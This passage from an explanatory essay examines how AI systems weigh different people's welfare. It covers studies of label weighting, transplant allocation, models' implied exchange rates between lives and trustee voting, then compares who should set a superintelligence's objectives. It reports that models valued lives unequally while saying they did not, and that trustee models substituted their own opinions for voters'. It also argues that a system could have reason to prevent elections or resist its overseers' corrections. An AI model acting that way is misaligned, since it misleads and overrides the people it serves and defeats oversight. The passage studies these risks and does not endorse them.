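
The target group gained 4 points in the last row, with little loss in the average. Doubling its weight without the priority for low scores raised its score by 9 to 10 points in the main collections, but a tenth of the people then received more than a third of the labels.

The weights had much less effect on the models that Ding and colleagues trained on these data. Across four combinations of weights in two of the collections, the average accuracy for each group in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Their method of picking labels beat random picking by at least 0.37 points in the same tests. A company that announces generous weights for a group when it collects data may therefore train a model that serves the group hardly any better. With a fifth of the labels, their models achieved 75–86%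 of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. These results come from artificial people, and real preferences may be harder to guess.

### Weights set in the open

A few systems have used weights that people set deliberately. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a project that built an allocator for 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on surplus food. Participants with different roles in the charity's work decided how much each group's vote should count. On a very small scale, this resembles Heyd and Segal's proposal for a vote on the weights.

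Wojtowicz and colleagues took their food distribution data from this project. Participants chose between recipients described by seven features, including poverty, distance and the time since the last donation. A simple weighted sum of the features, fitted to part of a person's choices, correctly predicted about 80% of the rest. The system had two layers of weights, one for features and one for groups of people. In pooled training, the second layer is implicit in the number of labels each person supplies. In WeBuildAI, a volunteer who thought donors had too much influence could point to the donors' weight and ask for a different one.

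Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did something similar for American heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues asked about the results of the whole system, such as whether 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list would justify 95 fewer transplants within a year of joining the list. They argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve and let a computer find the rule that achieves it.

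Twenty-six people from academic communities answered about 40 questions each. The researchers put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted each person's weights to add up to 1, and averaged the weights across people. They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted sum of the objectives and tested it on a simulation of April to December 2019.

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | New policy |
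|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplants for patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

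Measured by the averaged weights, the current policy achieved 66% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, and the new policy achieved 95%. A rule that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%. So most of the improvement would remain even if the respondents had the other five weights somewhat wrong.

This scaling makes every respondent's utility run from 0 to 1, so Zilberstein and colleagues are using relative utilitarianism, with every combination of the six objectives as the options. It gives a respondent with a sick relative the same influence as one with only an academic interest. The average also doesn't show that respondents disagree about patients who are hard to match. The standard deviation for that objective is larger than its average weight, so a few people must care about it far more than the rest.

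A larger problem is that the weights come from 26 people in universities, with no sample of patients, donors' families or the public. The procedure is open, and a transplant authority could repeat it with a representative sample.

### Weights inferred from a model's answers

A chatbot may weight some people's lives more than others' even if nobody specified those weights. In 2025 Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested for this in *Utility Engineering* by inferring weights from choices, as Weisbrod proposed for governments. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome.

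The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of held-back choices by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50%. Larger models were more consistent, and circular preferences occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. One of their diagrams illustrates this with an exchange rate of one American life for five Norwegian ones. They found that models valued lives unequally, although the same models, when asked directly, answered that they did not rank lives. The models also favoured some AI systems over animals.

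One criticism is that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that two lives count equally. Reversing the order of the options cancels out a tendency to answer "A", but not a slight association with a country's name that has nothing to do with the value of lives. If such an association is consistent, the method turns it into an exchange rate between lives.

A language model's answers can also depend on wording. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that tests of language models' cultural values are unreliable. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues found that a small model's support for tariffs and genetically modified food changed with how the proposal was phrased. A model that predicts accurately under one wording may still give different answers under another.

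It is also unclear how far the fitted utilities determine what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked how often they chose the option with the highest fitted utility. Larger models did so more often, but the small model that the team later retrained did so only 37% of the time. A hospital that used a language model to rank patients would need to test it on that task, because exchange rates from a questionnaire might not predict its rankings.

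Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace the small model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, a random sample of citizens discusses an issue and tries to agree. Here, a language model simulated all the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. Training on the assembly's answers raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions and visibly reduced its political bias. Developers can therefore change the weights a model expresses, but this result doesn't show that the new weights are the American public's. No citizen took part, and if a language model's own answers weight lives unequally, the answers it gives for simulated citizens may do so too.

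### Machines as delegates and trustees

A language model could also represent one person, for example by predicting how they would vote. Fulay and colleagues tested whether such a model votes differently as a delegate and as a trustee. They used GPT-4o to write 100 profiles of imaginary Americans and then had four models vote on behalf of each one.

As a delegate, a model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well the person would fare in the short and long term if they voted yes or no, then voted for the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion without giving it a profile.

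On policies where experts broadly agree, trustees mostly voted with the experts. On average, 75% of delegates' votes supported limits on carbon emissions, compared with nearly 100% of trustees' votes when the long term had most of the weight. On contested policies such as immigration and healthcare, trustees voted more often in line with the models' own opinions, which leaned liberal. The share of votes that matched GPT-4o's own opinion rose from 63% to 83%, and the shares for the other three models rose by 11 to 15 percentage points.

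The change was very uneven across voters.

| Imaginary voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's opinion | Trustee's votes that match |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income below $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income above $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Measured by people's stated preferences, the trustees gave Republicans and poorer voters much less weight than the delegates did. The result is harder to judge if weight depends on how well people's lives go. A poorer voter who opposes universal healthcare might still be better off with it, and a good trustee would then vote against that person's wishes. But a model that had attributed its own opinion to the voter would cast the same vote. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the voters are imaginary and the model's estimates can't be checked against real lives.

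## Who should specify the objectives of a powerful AI system?

A language model hurts nobody by voting badly for an imaginary voter, but the weights given to people's welfare would matter far more in a system that ran hospitals, police forces or an economy, especially if people could no longer overrule it. Several companies expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Whoever specifies its objectives, the results it tries to bring about, will also decide how much each person's welfare counts, even if they never write down a weight.

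The company that builds a powerful AI system could specify its objectives, or an elected government could. The system could instead maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, or a public procedure could set the objectives and keep revising them. To compare these answers, we assume that engineers can make a system pursue whatever objectives someone chooses. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered parts of the engineering harder than choosing the objectives.

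### The company that builds it

AI companies currently write the policies that their models are trained to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public to deliberate about values, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), neither has fully incorporated the results.

Leaving the choice to developers has practical advantages, since they know best how their systems fail, they can correct a mistake in days while a law might take years, and customers who dislike their choices can leave. But *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which concerns what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives and whether the people who live under it accept that authority. Even if a company chose the same weights for people's welfare as a fair observer would, people affected by the system could still ask why the company got to choose.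 The option to leave also doesn't protect people who were never customers.

Many developers accept this. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a 2023 statement in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said that the limits and goals of such systems should be set democratically, and that users should have a lot of control within those limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI.

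According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. If Ann, Ben and Cal each had their own system, no company would have to choose for all three, and nobody would have to add up their preferences. But the town can build only one project, so the three systems would still have to bargain or fight over it, and the residents with more computing power would probably do better. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour would soon become worthless and the ability to pay for computing would matter more.

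### The elected government

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using law to steer AI systems. Democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, transparent, accountable and open to the public, while most current training methods are none of these. Governments also already settle disputes between voters who disagree about values.

The objection to letting elected governments specify the objectives is that they don't weigh people fairly. The Dutch parties' tax plans gave less weight to the working poor than to people on middle incomes, and most governments give foreigners a weight close to 0, even though a superintelligence built in one country would affect all the others. Supporters can reply that people can at least challenge a government's weights, since voters can remove ministers, courts can strike down their decisions, and other countries can negotiate treaties. That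 is a good reply as long as those institutions keep working.

The law also leaves most choices open, so someone in government has to make them. It may forbid the town from flooding Dora's farm, but it doesn't determine whether a library is better than a road.

### One elected leader

One proposal is to align the system to the values of the person who won the election, such as a president or, in our town, the mayor. A legislature might have to approve each of the system's actions. Voters have already accepted that this person will make decisions they disagree with. The proposal also makes the system's task easier. Serving three residents would require it to compare their utilities, which it can't do from their choices alone. The mayor's ranking of the options already reflects how she weighs the residents' interests against each other, so the system can use that ranking instead.

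One commenter on *How can you align AI with humans when humans are not internally aligned?* suggests that most alignment researchers would be happy to align an AI with a single human or a small group. Another asks whether they would be happy if that human were Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un or Xi Jinping. Requiring an election rules out some candidates, but even a well-meaning leader can have inconsistent preferences, as the post's title implies. Aligning an AI with one person is therefore not simple, though it is simpler than aligning it with many.

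The proposal is wrong about what voters agree to. They choose someone to hold an office constrained by courts, a legislature and the threat of removal, which limit the harm a bad choice can do. Suppose Mayor Ann has a 50% chance of losing an election to Ben. By her weights, the library she would build scores 0.79 and the park he would build scores 0.40. The election therefore lowers her expected score from 0.79 to about 0.60, so a system that maximises this score has a reason to prevent the election.

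An ordinary mayor who tried to cancel an election would need clerks, police officers and judges to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. A powerful AI system might not need their cooperation. If Ann values elections for their own sake, the system will take this into account, but the town's elections then depend on her continuing to value them. Aligning the system to whoever holds the office doesn't help, because it still works for Ann until polling day. Approval by a legislature would help if the members understood what they were approving, but that would be difficult if the system proposed thousands of actions a day and was more persuasive than any of them.

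The town's loss depends partly on the mayor's implied weights. Suppose the system divides 90 units of resources among the three residents, and each resident's welfare is the logarithm of what they receive. The third column of the table gives the amount that would produce the same total welfare if shared equally.

| Mayor's weights for Ann, Ben and Cal | What each receives | Equally shared amount that is as good | Loss |
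|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 54, 18, 18 | 78 | 13% |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 81, 4.5, 4.5 | 35 | 61% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 88.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 12 | 86% |

If the system also made the town ten times as rich, Ben would get 180 units from the mayor in the second row but only 9 from the mayor in the last row. An equal division today would give him 30. This much extra wealth can therefore make up for moderate favouritism, but not for a leader who hardly cares about anyone else.

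The loss also depends on how much room people's values leave for trade. In the earlier example, Ann cared more about the library's opening hours and Ben about the recycling bins. If Ann decides both and lets Ben have his way on the bins, she loses 1 and he gains 19, so she will do it if his weight is more than 1/19 of hers. If each question were worth 10 to each of them, she would let him have his way on one only if she gave his welfare as much weight as her own. A commenter on *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, such as saving people who are dying of cancer. In such cases, even a leader with quite unfair weights would choose well.

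Finally, it matters whether anyone can undo the leader's decisions. A mayor who wastes 13% of the town's resources for four years does limited harm, and the next mayor may favour different people. If an AI system entrenches her values, the loss continues and no successor can offset it. A good leader might later tell the system to serve all of humanity, as some supporters suggest, but people most need that protection when their leader wouldn't provide it.

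### A weighted sum over everyone

The system could count everybody from the start. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues that a well-designed AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. It assumes that each person and the AI meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever every person does, and that everybody prefers the same option in at least one pair.

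Harsanyi's theorem requires the observer, here the AI, to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, and the post derives this from the other assumptions. Suppose everybody is indifferent between A and B but prefers C to D, while the AI prefers B to A. Replace A with a lottery that gives a tiny chance of C and otherwise A, and replace B with a lottery that gives the same tiny chance of D and otherwise B. Everybody prefers the first lottery, so the AI must too. But if the chance is small enough, the AI should still prefer the second lottery because it prefers B to A. This is a contradiction, so the AI can't prefer B, and by the same reasoning it can't prefer A. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the AI's objective is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

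The argument is appealing because any other kind of consistent AI will sometimes choose an option that everyone thinks is worse. Readers of the post raised several objections, one of which concerns people who would do better without the AI. Suppose one person gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same attitude to staples. If they fight over the universe, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips leaves the second person worse off than a fight would, so that person has a reason to sabotage it. A coin toss between paperclips and staples gives each a 50% chance, which both prefer to fighting. But no AI that maximises expected utility can strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its outcomes.

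The two people could toss the coin first and then build an AI for the winner. This works, but as one critic noted, the compromise is then in their agreement to toss the coin rather than in the AI's objective.

Another objection is that a system that counts whoever exists could raise its total by creating people who are easy to please, or by changing the tastes of those who are not. The post assumes a fixed group, such as everyone alive now, which removes this incentive but leaves out future people except where someone alive now cares about them. When asked about utility monsters, the post's author answered that we can multiply a monster's utilities by a small number, but the theorem doesn't determine that number or any other weight, so someone still has to choose them.

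### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky wanted a system to act on improved versions of people's wishes. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The system would act where these wishes agree.

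Under CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, a slight and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%. If the two sides were balanced, each person in the smaller group would have six times the weight of each person in the larger one. The system therefore still has to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on this basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

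Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the case for including everyone. Two physicists who disagree about an electron's mass can still agree to run an experiment. Similarly, people who disagree about what is right may be able to agree on a question for the system to answer, as long as nobody knows the answer yet. Ann has no argument that would persuade Cal to have the system follow her extrapolated wishes and not Ben's, so counting everybody is the obvious compromise. Counting everybody also gives the programmers less reason to take over the world, since they get no more than anyone else.

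Nobody can check the extrapolation. Yudkowsky warns against human politicians who claim to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He holds that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand. He thinks an AI is different, because a system powerful enough to grant any wish could kill Fred by obeying him. That is a reason not to grant dangerous wishes, but it doesn't show that the system correctly predicts what a wiser Fred would want. The language models that voted as trustees raised the same problem.

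Arbital proposes that the system should not intervene where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. It should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, but let people choose their own pizza toppings. If the system leaves the choice between the library and the park to the town, however, the town will decide through its usual politics, with whatever weights those politics imply. The Arbital page also describes CEV as too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks.

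Other critics reject preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that some values produce thriving societies and others produce failed states, so a system shouldn't simply aggregate what people want. This doesn't solve the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as thriving.

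### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), Tyler John defends a process that would respond to every person's values instead of following a majority. One of his arguments is that this hedges against moral error. Suppose ten equally large groups each have a different idea of how to use the world's resources, and only one of these uses has any real value. If a random group takes over, there is a 10% chance of getting all the value and a 90% chance of getting none. If each group controls a tenth of the resources, we are certain to get a tenth of the value. Under majority rule, a coalition of six groups could take everything and exclude the group that was right.

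The average is the same whether one group takes over or all ten share, so someone who is confident in their own view and happy to gamble might prefer to seek total control. Supporters of deep democracy reply that such attempts would set off a wasteful race and that the losers could end up with nothing. They admit that their argument is weakest for people who already have a lot of power. Those people are also the most likely to negotiate the terms, so a deal that gives everybody equal weight may be hard to reach. But equality may be the only arrangement simple enough for many people to agree on.

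Critics also complain that nobody has specified the system. Any actual rule for responding to everyone's values has to trade them off against each other. Some would rely on markets, which already let people pay more for what they care about most. But markets give people weight in proportion to their wealth, so relying on them requires first deciding how to distribute wealth.

### People who want to harm others

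Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that several ways of counting everyone would give dangerous people extra power. He begins with majority rule. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer the other 49% to suffer. In ordinary politics they wouldn't act on this, because persecuting half the population risks civil war. A powerful AI could remove that risk, and if it always did whatever would win a majority vote, it would harm the 49%.

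Equal-variance scaling has a different weakness. Suppose there are N options, and one man gives a 1 to a single option and a 0 to all the others. His standard deviation is about 1/√N, so scaling multiplies his numbers by about √N. Ordinary people rate many options near the top of their range and many near the bottom, so their standard deviation is about 0.5 and their multiplier is about 2. He can therefore outvote about √N/2 of them, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them. He can outvote about 500 people if there are a million options, and about 16 billion, more than everyone alive, if there are 10²¹.

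Cederborg thinks such numbers are realistic, because the options include every future AI design that the system might build. The scaling is mainly used to compare moral theories, where the danger is much smaller because an outcome is rarely good under one theory because it is bad under another. The 0–1 scale, which depends only on each person's range, doesn't have this flaw.

Cederborg's best-known example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which everyone has a delegate and the delegates bargain. If they fail to agree, a random person decides everything. Suppose 99% of people would give everyone a utility of 1, while 1% would harm everyone else, leaving each victim with a utility of −h. An ordinary person's expected utility if bargaining fails is then 0.99 − 0.01h.

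| Harm the 1% would do (h) | What an ordinary person can expect if talks fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

In the last row, ordinary people would be better off accepting 0, so the hostile 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone. Unlike Ben, who threatened to close his footpath to get a better deal, these people really want to cause harm, so a rule against bluffing wouldn't stop them. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random decider as the disagreement point.

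One fix is to let delegates propose only actions that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that among billions of people, every action makes somebody worse off, and so does doing nothing. Another fix is to replace the random draw with a majority vote if talks fail, but then a united majority can again do as it likes.

Some people reply that nobody who learned more and thought clearly would still want to torture others. They may be right, but this is a guess about human nature, and a wrong guess would be catastrophic. Harsanyi thought we should exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, from the sum. This seems right for clear cases, but someone has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and a majority might apply the label to a minority's religion. Others argue that the first powerful systems will follow instructions, so people can work out how to count everyone later, with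 the systems' help. In the discussion of his post, Cederborg accepts that such systems might help somewhat but doubts that they make the analysis less urgent.

Cederborg believes the underlying problem is that these designs give people no meaningful influence over what the system aims to do to them in particular. Ben would have one vote in billions on how the system should treat him. Cederborg would give each person a special say over objectives that refer to them. This resembles a right more than a weight, and it has a drawback. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the final say over even one private matter, the result can violate the Pareto condition. That drawback seems worth accepting to prevent torture, but a town would struggle to build a library if every resident could veto anything that affected them.

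### A continuing public procedure

People who can't agree on objectives may still agree on how to choose them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, which doesn't require settling which moral theory is true. He considers three ways to find these principles: looking for values that most traditions share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's views through social choice methods such as voting.

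Before a vote can combine people's views, someone has to decide how it will work. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, sorted these decisions in 2020 into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what the views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argued that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can begin. All three mattered in the town, where counting Dora, letting Cal exaggerate or switching to equal variance could change the winner without changing any resident's preferences.

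Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that social choice theory can help developers decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. They are responding to problems with current training, such as unrepresentative data and models that don't account for how much people differ. Developers can use the theory to work out what a rule will do, for example whether a voter can gain by lying, but Arrow's theorem shows that they can't use it to find a rule with every desirable property.

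*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore treats aggregation as only part of democratic control, and would also give the public a say in a system's objectives, design and infrastructure. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sorts such participation into levels, ranging from a company consulting people and then doing as it pleases to the public having real control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's deliberations so far are closer to the bottom of this scale.

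In the town, a random panel of residents might set the system's weights for one year, together with a minimum level of welfare for everyone. A trustee could speak for Dora, and a court could suspend any decision while it heard a complaint. The next panel would see the results and could change the weights. The main advantage over a single calculation is that people can correct mistakes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly calls for systems that people can contest and realign as their understanding of their own values changes.

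A procedure is slow, however, and someone still decides how to choose the panel and what to ask it. More seriously, a powerful system could influence the people who supervise it. If its objective uses this year's weights, it has a reason to stop next year's panel from changing them, just as Mayor Ann's system had a reason to prevent an election. Supporters can reply that engineers should build the system to accept corrections, and that governments should limit its power until someone can show that it does. This reply depends on engineering that nobody has yet mastered, but so do the other three answers. If the engineering partly fails, the public is better off if it can still change the system.

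### The dispute of November 2026

Under each of these answers, some people choose the objectives, at least at the start. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should keep deciding after that. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

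Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free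 will*, reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements.

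On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that, on the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggested.

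The comparison with cars is persuasive where people agree on the objective. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and statistics can show which driver has fewer. But no safety record can show that the library is better than the park, because Ann and Ben disagree about what counts as better. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also hard to apply when a task involves weights. A system that allocates donor hearts completes a task from beginning to end, but it also decides whether a patient from a poor area gets a transplant before one who would live longer. AI systems would set everyone's weights in a possible economy that Amodei described in a 2024 essay that Mills cites, where they distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

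The slogan that people must remain in control doesn't specify which people. A company's board, a president or a panel of residents could each control a superintelligence, and they might give Ben's welfare very different weights.
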